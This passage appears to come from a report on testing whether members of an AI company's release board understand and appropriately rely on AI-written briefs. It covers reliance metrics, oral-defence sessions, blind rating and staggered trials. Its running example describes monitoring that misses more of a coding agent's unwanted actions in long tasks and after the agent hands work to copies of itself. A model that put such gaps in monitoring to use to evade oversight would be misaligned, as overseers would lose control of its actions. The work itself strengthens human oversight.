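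Guo and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments and came to explain some of the results differently. Bansal and colleagues had given people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations from the AI brought no clear improvement, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake reviews that even someone who chose ideally between its answers and theirs would have done little better than the AI alone. A board would likewise learn little from test questions the AI almost never got wrong.

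The method's weak point is the benchmark. If some of the board's 32 disagreements depended on facts missing from the file, no reader could have settled them, and the benchmark of 82 is too high. Guo and colleagues also offer a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together, but it needs far more data than a board can supply. Instead, the expert panel could mark which questions can be settled from the file, and the testers could calculate the benchmark from those alone. Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' measure leaves out whether people reject wrong advice. The reliance level does leave this out, but discrimination loss accounts for it.

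Guo and colleagues' method can also weight mistakes by severity, which is useful for release decisions. Testers could count a reckless release as ten times worse than a needless delay. A board that does well on a simple count of mistakes might then score much worse.

### When the AI gives its reasons

Most briefs argue for their recommendation, and the argument may affect reliance more than the recommendation does. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those without it, especially when the AI recommended rejecting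 an idea. Compared with recommendations alone, adding written reasons made evaluators more compliant but did not improve their decisions.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper as saying that the reasons "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In a productive override, a person rejects a wrong recommendation. According to Wright, the reasons led evaluators to turn down more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

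The 2025 version reports that both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators working alone, while the later version reports an improvement only for the group given recommendations without reasons. In both versions, adding reasons brought no benefit over the recommendation alone. The answer key was a panel's opinion, so a "productive" override is one where the evaluator agreed with the panel rather than the AI. Experts often disagree about which new ideas are promising, as the researchers in *TASTE* did, so some of those overrides may have been mistakes.

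SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a similar result from Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox", but the August 2026 revision reported that the differences between the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and concluded that no single kind works best everywhere. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, highlighted words helped people correct their own mistakes without making them clearly more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Fluent prose may therefore lead people to accept more of an AI's mistakes than simpler explanations do, but no one has compared the two on a decision like a release.

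A board can't simply remove the reasons from its briefs, because members who saw only recommendations might vote slightly better but be less able to explain their votes. To measure this trade-off, the designers can have all members make a first judgement, then give half of them only the recommendation and the other half the full brief, and swap the groups on the next case. If members keep fewer correct judgements when they see the reasons, the board should have them write down their own view before they see the full brief.

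### When no answer is right

All these measures require a known right answer, and some of the board's most important choices don't have one. The expert panel may judge that keeping the one-hour limit and running the three-month trial are equally defensible. Hullman et al. (2025) argue that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if they can define the best response to the information those people had. Without that standard, testers can still measure how much the AI influences members, but they can't conclude that members relied on it too much.

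**Randomised leanings.** Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured influence by randomising the AI's recommendations. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out what causes what from data) to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For four analysis decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

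The practitioners chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about the analysis. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because the agent's options were assigned at random. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But the earlier choices affected the result, and the options the agent favored in the analysis were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the practitioners repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

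The board's designers could write two honest briefs, one arguing for the one-hour limit and one for the trial, and randomly assign one to each member. If seven out of ten readers of the trial brief voted for the trial, compared with three out of ten readers of the other brief, the choice of brief would have moved the vote by 40 percentage points. Nine members are too few to estimate this well from a single case, so the designers would have to pool several cases. A large effect would show that the AI was settling questions the company had left to the members' judgement. It wouldn't show that anyone made a mistake, since both options were defensible. The designers could use the same method to measure the effect of the assumptions behind a brief, which may be where an AI has the most influence.

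**Weight of advice.** When the answer is a number, testers can measure how far a member moves towards the AI's estimate:

*Weight of advice* = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a member expects monitoring to catch 60% of unwanted actions in customers' four-hour tasks. The AI's estimate is 80%, and the member's final estimate is 75%. The weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the member ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Some researchers drop the minus signs, as in the formula Campagner and colleagues give. A member who moved from 60% to 50%, away from the advice, would then get 0.5, the same as one who moved to 70%. Testers should keep the signs. They should also leave out cases where the first estimate was close to the AI's, because dividing by a tiny difference gives meaningless results.

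Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, point out that this measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. The best weight depends on how accurate the member and the AI are. Suppose the member's errors have a typical size of *m* and the AI's have a typical size of *a*. If the errors are independent and don't lean in either direction, the most accurate average gives the AI a weight of *m*² ÷ (*m*² + *a*²). When the member's errors are typically twice as large, this weight is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. But estimates based on the same evidence tend to have the same errors. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the AI would rise to 1, and the member's estimate would add nothing. A board that wants its members' estimates to be useful should therefore give them some evidence the AI doesn't have, such as conversations with customers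 or with the monitoring engineers.

**Confidence and forecasts.** Without a track record on four-hour tasks, the board can't work out *m* and *a*, but it can learn something from forecasts that resolve. Members already forecast the result of the customer audit before the brief arrives. If they forecast it again after reading the brief, the testers can score both forecasts. Suppose a member puts the chance of a shortfall at 40% before reading the brief and at 15% after. If the audit finds a shortfall, the member's Brier score worsens from 0.36 to 0.72. If it doesn't, the score improves from 0.16 to 0.02. Over many forecasts, the average change shows whether following the AI made members more accurate.

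The testers can also check calibration, which is whether events that members consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. AI advice can damage calibration without anyone noticing, as in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, where wrong advice lowered people's accuracy and raised their confidence. Calibration takes a long time to measure from a board's regular decisions, because nine members' forecasts of one audit all depend on the same event. The testers should ask members to forecast many small outcomes, such as monthly catch rates and the number of customer complaints.

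### What good reliance leaves out

A member could score well on all these measures by knowing when the AI is likely to be right, without understanding the subject. Suppose the AI states its confidence in each answer, and most of its mistakes come when that confidence is below 80%. A member who follows the AI when its confidence is above 80%, and otherwise keeps their own answer, could have high ratios and a low discrimination loss after barely reading the file. People use such cues. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment, participants who knew how accurate the AI was were better at choosing when to follow it than participants who saw which words had influenced it.

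A board that defers on technical details needs to know when to trust its adviser. But that skill works only while the adviser keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. If a new model is confidently wrong about long tasks, the member with the 80% rule will follow it. That member also can't tell a regulator why the limit is one hour or say what should happen if monitoring gets worse.

The measures can also miss a member's strong understanding of the subject. If a member's first judgements are all correct, the AI has no mistakes to correct, so the member's relative AI reliance is undefined (0 divided by 0). A member who rejects a wrong recommendation because they dislike its tone can also get the same credit as one who found the flaw. Testers can tell such members apart only by asking for their reasons, which the members must give without the brief in front of them.

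## Asking decision-makers to explain and defend a decision unaided

Testers learn more about whether board members understand a decision by having them explain and defend it unaided than by asking them to rate their own understanding. Ratings are the easiest to collect, since the company could send round a form after each vote with a scale from 1 to 7, but they are a poor guide to how well members understand the decision.

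### Why self-ratings fail

Rozenblit and Keil first showed the illusion of explanatory depth with everyday objects, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a zipper, work. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had to explain. They also overestimated their grasp of causes more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Release decisions depend on understanding causes, the kind of knowledge for which self-ratings are least reliable.

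A member's explanation is better evidence of their understanding than a fall in their rating after they give it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained, such as how snow forms. Ratings can fall just because people give them twice, so two of the experiments included a group that explained nothing. A member who drops from 6 to 3 after trying to explain the one-hour limit may therefore only have become more modest in general.

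Meyers and colleagues list several possible causes of the illusion. One that matters for people using AI is that they may mistake being able to look something up for knowing it. AI may strengthen the illusion even when it adds no information. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned texts prepared by the researchers. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third had nothing to read. The chatbot group showed the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than the group given the texts directly.

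That experiment was small, and some of its measures of quality, such as length and variety of vocabulary, have little to do with accuracy. But both groups had the same text, so the difference between them probably came from how they received it. Members who question the AI in conversation may end up more confident, and less able to explain the decision, than members who read the same material as a document.

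In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test and then asked how many they had solved. The 246 people in the first study had to consult ChatGPT on every problem. On average, they guessed that they had solved 16.5 problems, but they had solved 13.0. For the second study, the researchers split 452 people into groups with and without ChatGPT and promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

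| Second study | Average guess | Average score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, presents the results as evidence that AI distorts people's judgement of their own performance. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a gap that widens with AI. The second study supports neither reading, because both groups overestimated their performance by almost the same amount.

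The more useful finding for a tester is that a person's guess was a poor guide to their own score. In the first study, guesses and scores had a correlation of 0.32, so the guesses accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores. Average confidence was 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. People with more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at judging their own performance, which is discouraging for a board at an AI developer.

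Testers also cannot correct self-ratings by subtracting a standard amount. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group guessed too low on average. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.9 of a question and the group with ordinary AI by 0.5, but the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

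A company that relies on ratings may also conclude, without checking, that its briefs work. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested AI-written explanations of charts that show how a model reached its output. The explanations raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone understood the charts better. Koch describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

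### The Personal Understanding Statement

Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to treat their own understanding as a claim that needs evidence. Their method, which builds on an outline by Bloomfield, uses two documents. Experts write an Understanding Basis, which sets out the argument and evidence for a decision and says why they are good enough. The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, whose main claim is that they understand this material well enough to make the decision. Four smaller claims support it, one for each thing the decision-maker has to understand. In the board's case on four-hour tasks, they would cover the following:

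| What to understand | In the four-hour case |
|---|---|
| The safety argument | Why the test results might justify a small trial but not four hours for everyone |
| The system in its surroundings | How the model, the monitoring, the employees who approve each hour's work and the customers affect one another |
| The decision and its consequences | What could go wrong in a trial, what customers lose if the board refuses, and who can stop it |
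| The choice of decision | Why the board is voting on hours and not, for instance, on whether the model may hand work to copies of itself |

The last claim is a gate: a member who can't support it fails, however well they do on the other three.

For each claim, the member also states whether their understanding is *direct grasp* or *warranted deference*. Direct grasp means they can reconstruct, explain and defend that part of the case themselves. Warranted deference means they rely on the people who produced that part, and they must write down their grounds for trusting them. "The engineers are experts" would hardly be enough, but "the engineers' forecasts came close in each of the last three audits" might be.

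The statement also includes a register of what the member does not understand. For every entry, the member answers two separate questions: how well do I grasp this, and does my decision depend on grasping it? A board member's register might look like this:

| Item | Grasp | Does the vote depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the monitoring software recognises an unwanted action | Its role only | No, only on how often it succeeds | Record the gap and carry on |
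| Why monitoring misses more in long tasks | Partial | Yes | Learn more, or give grounds for trusting the engineers |
| How carefully employees make the hourly checks | None | Yes | Find out, or do not vote for the trial |

The second question is the method's best idea, because it lets a busy person stay ignorant of many things without being negligent. If a member says that the vote doesn't depend on an item, the tester can also probe that claim by asking what would happen if the item turned out to be false.

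In the fictional robotics trial, four team members each drafted the part of a statement that dealt with one of the four things. Writing it made them admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the underlying analysis. One did not understand where the case's probability of 1 in 10,000 came from or what a delay would cost, and recorded that the decision depended on both. Another was uneasy because the argument seemed complete, and noted that a good case can make people feel they understand it before they do.

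The register is still a self-report, so it misses the unnoticed gaps that make up the illusion of explanatory depth. The team member who covered the choice of decision recorded no gaps, which could mean that they understood it completely or that they never had the doubts that lead to understanding. Members should therefore fill in the register after they have tried to explain the decision. Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that they will be more candid then, even about parts they were never asked to explain.

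### Tests and their pass marks

Barrett and colleagues back the statement with tests, several of which a board could adapt almost unchanged. Besides the planted-error tests, they include these:

| Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Explain the system without notes to a colleague from another department, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can restate the dangers and controls correctly, and the decision-maker never falls back on "the case says so" |
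| Write a page on the system and its risks for a production-line worker | A non-specialist reader can answer basic questions correctly, and no simplification misleads |
| Predict the effect of six changes that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the capacity of the human overseers | At least five predictions are right or well reasoned |
| Spend 90 minutes looking for objections that nobody has recorded | At least two are new and credible |
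| Name the evidence that would reverse the recommendation, in either direction | Each condition is concrete and measurable, and bears on an important claim |

Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but did not try them, so it is unknown how reliable or valid they are, or whether senior people would be willing to complete them.

Some of the pass marks have faults that can be seen without running the tests. In one version of the prediction test, decision-makers pass if they record a prediction before the answer is given, even if the prediction is wrong. That rule prevents cheating but doesn't measure understanding. Decision-makers also grade several of their own answers, including the one about how their decision would change if the company used the coding agent more widely, which brings back the problem with self-ratings. The project group grades other answers by consensus, but its members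 built the case and may share its blind spots. A board should use outside judges and score predictions on whether they are right.

### Oral defence in a university course

Universities have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since students can now submit AI-written work they don't understand. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) describes a response for small physics classes. Students may use AI if they disclose it, and each student defends an assignment in person for at most ten minutes. Engelhardt removes the comments from their code before the defence, because AI-written code comes with comments that a student could simply read aloud.

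The student gives a short overview without interruption, walks through two or three passages of code that Engelhardt picks, explains what each graph means physically, and gives reasons to trust the results. Engelhardt scores five dimensions on a four-level scale: the code, the method, the physics and its vocabulary, the interpretation of the results, and verification (how the student checked the results). A student who scores below "functional" on verification fails, whatever the total score.

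When students explain code, Engelhardt listens for whether they can say what a line is for. A student who says that a line is where Newton's second law enters the program has understood it, but saying that it "sets v equal to v plus a times dt" is only reading it out. A board member can similarly read out a decision by saying that the limit is one hour because monitoring caught 95% of unwanted actions in short tasks and 70% in long ones. The figures are right, but the member hasn't said why they should lead to a limit.

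Students can prepare with an AI by pasting in the stripped code and rehearsing fluent answers about what each part is for. Engelhardt argues that they cannot rehearse answers to follow-up questions that depend on their previous answer, such as which graphs would change if the mass doubled. Engelhardt also argues that students who practice until they can answer such questions have learned what the course set out to teach.

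The argument about drilling is only partly true for a board. A member who practises with an AI will probably understand more afterwards, but if that AI also wrote the brief, it may pass on the brief's mistakes along with its reasons. The argument about follow-up questions depends on the examiner thinking of something the AI did not, but current models can produce dozens of likely questions in a minute. Testers should base some questions on facts that neither the member nor the AI has seen.

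Engelhardt's evidence for the per-assignment defences is thin. It comes from one semester of informal defences in courses of three and five students, without comment-stripping or a formal rubric. Engelhardt reports that real and performed understanding could be told apart within minutes, but this is one examiner's impression, and the scoring thresholds, by Engelhardt's own account, still need calibration. The protocol is useful to a board mainly for its design.

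### A one-hour session for one board member

The session below uses the rehearsal case on four-hour tasks. It takes place a few days after the vote, once everyone knows about the handovers. The member in this example voted for the three-month trial and brings no notes. Staff supply one page with the three options and the main test results: monitoring caught 384 of 400 unwanted actions in short tasks and 66 of 100 in long ones, and 30 of the 34 misses in long tasks followed a handover. This page serves the same purpose as Engelhardt's stripped code. It leaves out the brief's reasons but supplies the facts, so the session doesn't become a memory test.

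| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The member explains the vote, without interruption, to a listener who has not seen the case |
| 10–25 | A challenger asks questions, while the listener writes down the argument in another room |
| 25–40 | The challenger reads out three changed assumptions, and the member writes an answer to each before discussing it |
| 40–50 | The member names evidence that would move the vote to four hours for everyone, and evidence that would move it back to one hour |
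| 50–60 | The member lists up to three things they do not understand and says whether the vote depends on each |

The challenger asks every member the same five questions:

- What happens between the model taking an unwanted action and a person stopping it?
- If the trial runs for three months without a reported incident, what will you have learned?
- Which part of the argument are you taking on trust, and why?
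- What did the AI decide that you didn't? (Engelhardt asks students this.)
- Why is the board voting on hours, when it could vote on handovers?

The opening question asks for the steps in between so that describing what monitoring does is not a sufficient answer. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* explains that people often take "How does this work?" as a question about what a thing does or how to operate it. A board member asked how monitoring works could therefore truthfully reply that it catches unwanted actions. A good answer to the question about a quiet trial is that the board will have learned rather little, because monitoring that misses a third of unwanted actions in long tasks would also produce few reports.

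The challenger should follow up on the answers, because members can easily rehearse for a fixed list of questions once it leaks. But a challenger who improvises freely will question some members harder than others. A reasonable compromise is to allow the challenger two follow-ups per question, one to ask for a reason and one to change a fact the member has just relied on.

The three changed assumptions are the centre of the session.

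| Changed assumption | What the member should work out |
|---|---|
| Staff discover that they counted every caught action in long tasks twice | The overall catch rate hardly moves, from 90% to 89%, but the rate for long tasks falls from 66% to 49%, so the case for the trial is much weaker |
| Staff discover that 100 of the caught actions in short tasks were harmless, and remove them from the count | The overall rate falls to 87.5%, but the rate for long tasks is still 66%, so the case for the trial hardly changes |
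| A customer splits each four-hour job into five 48-minute tasks and has the model hand each one to a new copy of itself | The 96% rate for short tasks is no longer a safe guide, because most of the known misses in long tasks followed a handover |

The first two questions belong together. A member who looks only at the overall rate will reverse the two answers, and one who assumes every change is bad will get the second wrong. Members may use a calculator, since the test is not about arithmetic. The third question has no numerical answer, so the expert panel should agree beforehand on which answers it will accept.

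Raters award up to three marks for each part of the session, and none if the member shows nothing of what the sheet describes.

| Part | One mark | Two marks | Three marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Repeats figures or reasons from the brief | Connects the vote to what monitoring misses | Also leaves the listener able to restate the argument and its main weakness |
| Defence | Mostly appeals to the brief or the staff | Gives reasons for most answers | Also concedes a real weakness and says how it affects the vote |
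| Prediction | One change right, with a reason | Two right | Three right |
| Reversal | A vague condition, such as "if it proved unsafe" | One concrete, measurable condition | One in each direction |
| Limits | Names a gap | Says correctly whether the vote depends on it | Also says how to close the gap, or why it is safe to leave it |

There is always a gap to name, because nobody has told the members how often the *caught* actions in long tasks followed a handover.

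The scoring follows Engelhardt's example in making one part compulsory. A member needs at least two marks for prediction, the third row of the table, to pass. Suppose one member scores 3, 3, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 11, and another scores 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 10. The first speaks better and has the higher total, but fails on prediction. The board should see all five marks, because this difference isn't visible in the total. The two-mark threshold is a guess until the designers have tried the session on the engineers and managers in their pilot.

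### Two blind raters

Neither rater attends the session. As with the written answers, they work separately and don't know who each member is or which version of the brief that member read. The designers give them transcripts with names replaced by codes, and with job titles, references to past careers, and hesitations such as "um" removed. The raters mark all nine explanations first, then all nine defences in a new random order, and so on, so that a strong explanation doesn't raise a member's marks for the later parts. They need the fact sheet beside them, because a listener can perfectly restate a mistaken account.

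Nine members and five parts give 45 pairs of marks. Suppose that the raters give the same mark in 30 of them, or 67%. Some of that agreement is luck. If both raters give no marks 10% of the time, one mark 20%, two marks 40% and three marks 30%, they would agree by chance in 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 30% of cases. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.67 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.52

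A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. At 0.52, the marks are too rough to rank individual members. This version of kappa counts a difference of one mark the same as a difference of three, so the designers should also report how many answers the raters scored two or more marks apart. They can send those answers to a third rater and rewrite any line of the scoring sheet that keeps causing disputes.

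### Eloquence, seniority and memorised text

Two raters can agree closely because the same polished answer impressed them both. In a 1973 experiment, Donald Naftulin and colleagues introduced an actor to audiences of professional educators as an expert named Dr Fox. The actor gave a lively lecture full of contradictions and invented terms, and the audiences rated it favourably. The experiment was small and had no comparison lecture, but it shows how easily delivery and an impressive title can make up for poor content. Transcripts remove the speaker's voice and title, but fluent sentences can still impress raters.

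Seniority affects the session as well as the marks. A challenger who works for the company may hesitate to press the chair, and a chair is used to swapping awkward questions for more comfortable ones. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, report three studies with 607 people in which power made people generally more overconfident but had only a small effect on the illusion of explanatory depth. Senior members may therefore sound surer than their colleagues without understanding any more or less. The challenger should come from outside the company and have permission to repeat a question until the member answers it.

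Memorised text is the hardest of the three to spot because it is often correct. A member who has read the brief twice can reproduce its argument in the right order with the right figures. The designers can highlight passages in each transcript that closely match the brief, and raters can then look for anything the member has added. Raters shouldn't deduct marks for matching passages, since there are few ways to word a fact such as monitoring having missed 34 actions out of 100.

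A more direct check is to mix two decoys in with the transcripts. One is a fluent explanation that an AI system writes using only the brief. The other is a sound explanation that a monitoring engineer gives in clumsy, unfinished sentences. If the raters prefer the AI's version, the scoring sheet rewards style, and the designers need to fix it before they score any board members.

Prediction questions are less susceptible to all three influences than narration is. The brief contains no answer to memorise, because the designers invented the change after the AI had written the brief. Raters also check answers against a key, which is the same whatever the member's rank. A member who answers the double-counting question by speaking elegantly for two minutes about the importance of accurate data would earn nothing, while one who says, "Total's about the same, long ones drop to half, I'd stop the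 trial," would earn the mark.

Prediction questions also have weaknesses. A member who guesses whether a rate will rise or fall will be right half the time, and will get three such questions right one time in eight, so members must also give a reason to earn each mark. A numerate member could work out the 49% without seeing that it matters, so the answer must also say what happens to the case for the trial. The board also has to account for its decisions to the public, and a member may predict well without being able to do this. A member who passes on prediction but leaves the listener confused still needs to work on the explanation.

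Each changed assumption works properly only once, because members will talk after their sessions, and anyone who hears about the double-counted actions will know to look at the long tasks. The designers should either hold all nine sessions on the same day or keep members apart until the last one ends. They should also write new changes for the next case.

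## Measuring how understanding changes over repeated use

Suppose the board's designers give every member an unaided test before the company adopts its AI system and another a year later, and the average score falls from 62 out of 100 to 56. The AI may have weakened the members' understanding, but the second test may also have been harder, or the membership may have changed. If two members of a nine-person board who scored 77 leave and two who score 50 replace them, the average falls from 62 to 56 without anyone losing any skill.

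A before-and-after comparison can also make a harmful tool look good, because people improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked unaided at first. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point for an AI hint showing where one object belonged, and then everyone worked unaided again. Between the two unaided tests, the group with the smallest deduction per hint improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, while the group without AI improved by 1.95. Without that comparison, the first group's improvement could have been mistaken for a benefit of the AI. Those with the smallest deduction may have benefited less from practice, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

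### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, avoid this problem by comparing people who have different histories with the AI at the same point in time. They define four effects, illustrated here with invented scores on today's case. People who have never had the AI score 62, and people who have it today for the first time score 70. People who have had it on every case, including today's, score 75, while people who had it on every case until the testers withdrew it today score 56.

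| Effect | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always assisted with never assisted | 75 − 62 = +13 |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time with never assisted | 70 − 62 = +8 |
| Habituation | Always assisted with assisted for the first time | 75 − 70 = +5 |
| Skilling | Assisted until today with never assisted | 56 − 62 = −6 |

In this example, the tool helps while unaided skill falls. The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, but the skilling effect can't be calculated from either. A company that recorded only aided scores would see them rise with use and might conclude that its board was learning. If the AI then failed just before a vote, its regular users' scores would drop 19 points. Thirteen of those points are the AI's missing help, and the other six are skill they would have had if they had never used it.

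The immediate and habituation effects can have opposite signs. If the AI lowers scores at first but raises them with use, members should practise with it in rehearsals before using it for real decisions. If it raises scores at first and the benefit then shrinks, members may be accepting its advice too readily, or may have become annoyed with it and begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to determine which. The board could also check its reliance records, which distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

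Separating the effects also helps explain changes over time. Suppose the global effect is +10 on the first case and +13 on the fourth. Nobody had used the AI before the first case, so all ten points were an immediate effect. The three-point rise since then combines two changes. The immediate effect fell from 10 to 8, perhaps because members know the subject better and need less help, and habituation added 5.

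A negative skilling effect can mean either that the AI users lost skill or that they improved less than the other group. If everyone scored 62 at the start of the trial, the AI users lost six points, but if everyone scored 50, both groups improved. The board would want to know which happened, because members who missed out on learning need more practice, while members who are losing skill may need to use the AI less. The designers should still test everyone before the AI arrives, as long as they don't rely on that test alone.

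### Staggered starts and stops

Each person can have only one history of AI access, so the testers need people with different histories. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" design randomly assigns people to have the AI for every case, for none, from a later case onwards, or only up to a certain case. A trial with four cases has eight possible histories.

| Path | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
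|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts at 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts at 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts at 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stops at 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stops at 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stops at 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

The global effect is the difference between the "always" and "never" groups' scores on case 4. The first-time score, used for the immediate and habituation effects, comes from people who start at case 4, and the withdrawn score, used for the skilling effect, comes from people who stop at case 4. Comparisons on earlier cases can include more people, because those who start at case 4 count as "never" until then, and those who stop at case 4 count as "always". Scores from people who stop earlier can show whether they recover. Those who stop at case 2 also work unaided on cases 3 and 4, and if their scores climb back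 to those of the "never" group, the loss was temporary.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the algorithm was removed.

Many trials instead randomly assign each case to be done with or without the algorithm, so everyone does some of both. This is convenient, but after a few cases everyone's past experience is a mix of the two. In the invented example, assume that a person who has had the AI on half of their past cases shows half of each long-run effect. Their aided score is 72.5, halfway between 70 and 75, and their unaided score is 59, halfway between 62 and 56. The difference, 13.5, is close to the true global effect of 13 only because the aided score is 2.5 points too low and the unaided score is 3 points too low, so the errors nearly cancel.

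Without that luck, tossing a coin for each case gives a wrong estimate of the AI's effect. If people lose skill but there is no habituation, the aided score is 70 and the unaided score is 59, a difference of 11, when the true effect is 8. The extra three points are damage the AI has done to people's unaided work, counted as a benefit. If there is habituation but no loss of skill, the difference is 10.5 when the true effect is 13. Wang and Baiocchi prove a version of this second result. When people become more willing to follow an algorithm that is right more often than not, tossing a coin for each case understates the algorithm's effect, and the error grows as the trial gets longer.

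The board's test of deliberately wrong briefs also switches members between kinds of advice. This can show how members react to advice now, but it can't show how a year of briefs has affected them.

The staggered design, however, gives noisier results than the coin toss because it compares different people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than the coin toss only with about 175 decision-makers or more, even when past use had the strongest influence they tried. With nine members, each path would have about one person. The design also assumes that one person's use of the AI doesn't affect anyone else. This is unrealistic for a board whose members deliberate together, so the design suits rehearsals in which members work alone.

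A board that already uses AI can no longer measure first use. It can still ask managers with similar experience to work through the same rehearsal cases without AI and treat them as the "never" group. Because these managers are not randomly assigned, they may differ from the board members in other ways, and a test at the start would reveal only some of those differences.

### Evidence that unaided skill falls

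*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence from experienced professionals, a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that detects polyps. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

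The fall in detection may have causes other than lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections. The patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they search for polyps. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if skill had declined. An earlier randomised trial found that this class of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that doctors came to depend on its help, although people can become less attentive when using a tool that adds little. The study is a reason to run a better one, but the six-point fall is not a reliable estimate of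 lost skill.

Randomised trials avoid these objections, but so far they have mostly been short and used simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where the model had already been given the solutions to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The table shows how participants did on these.

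| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

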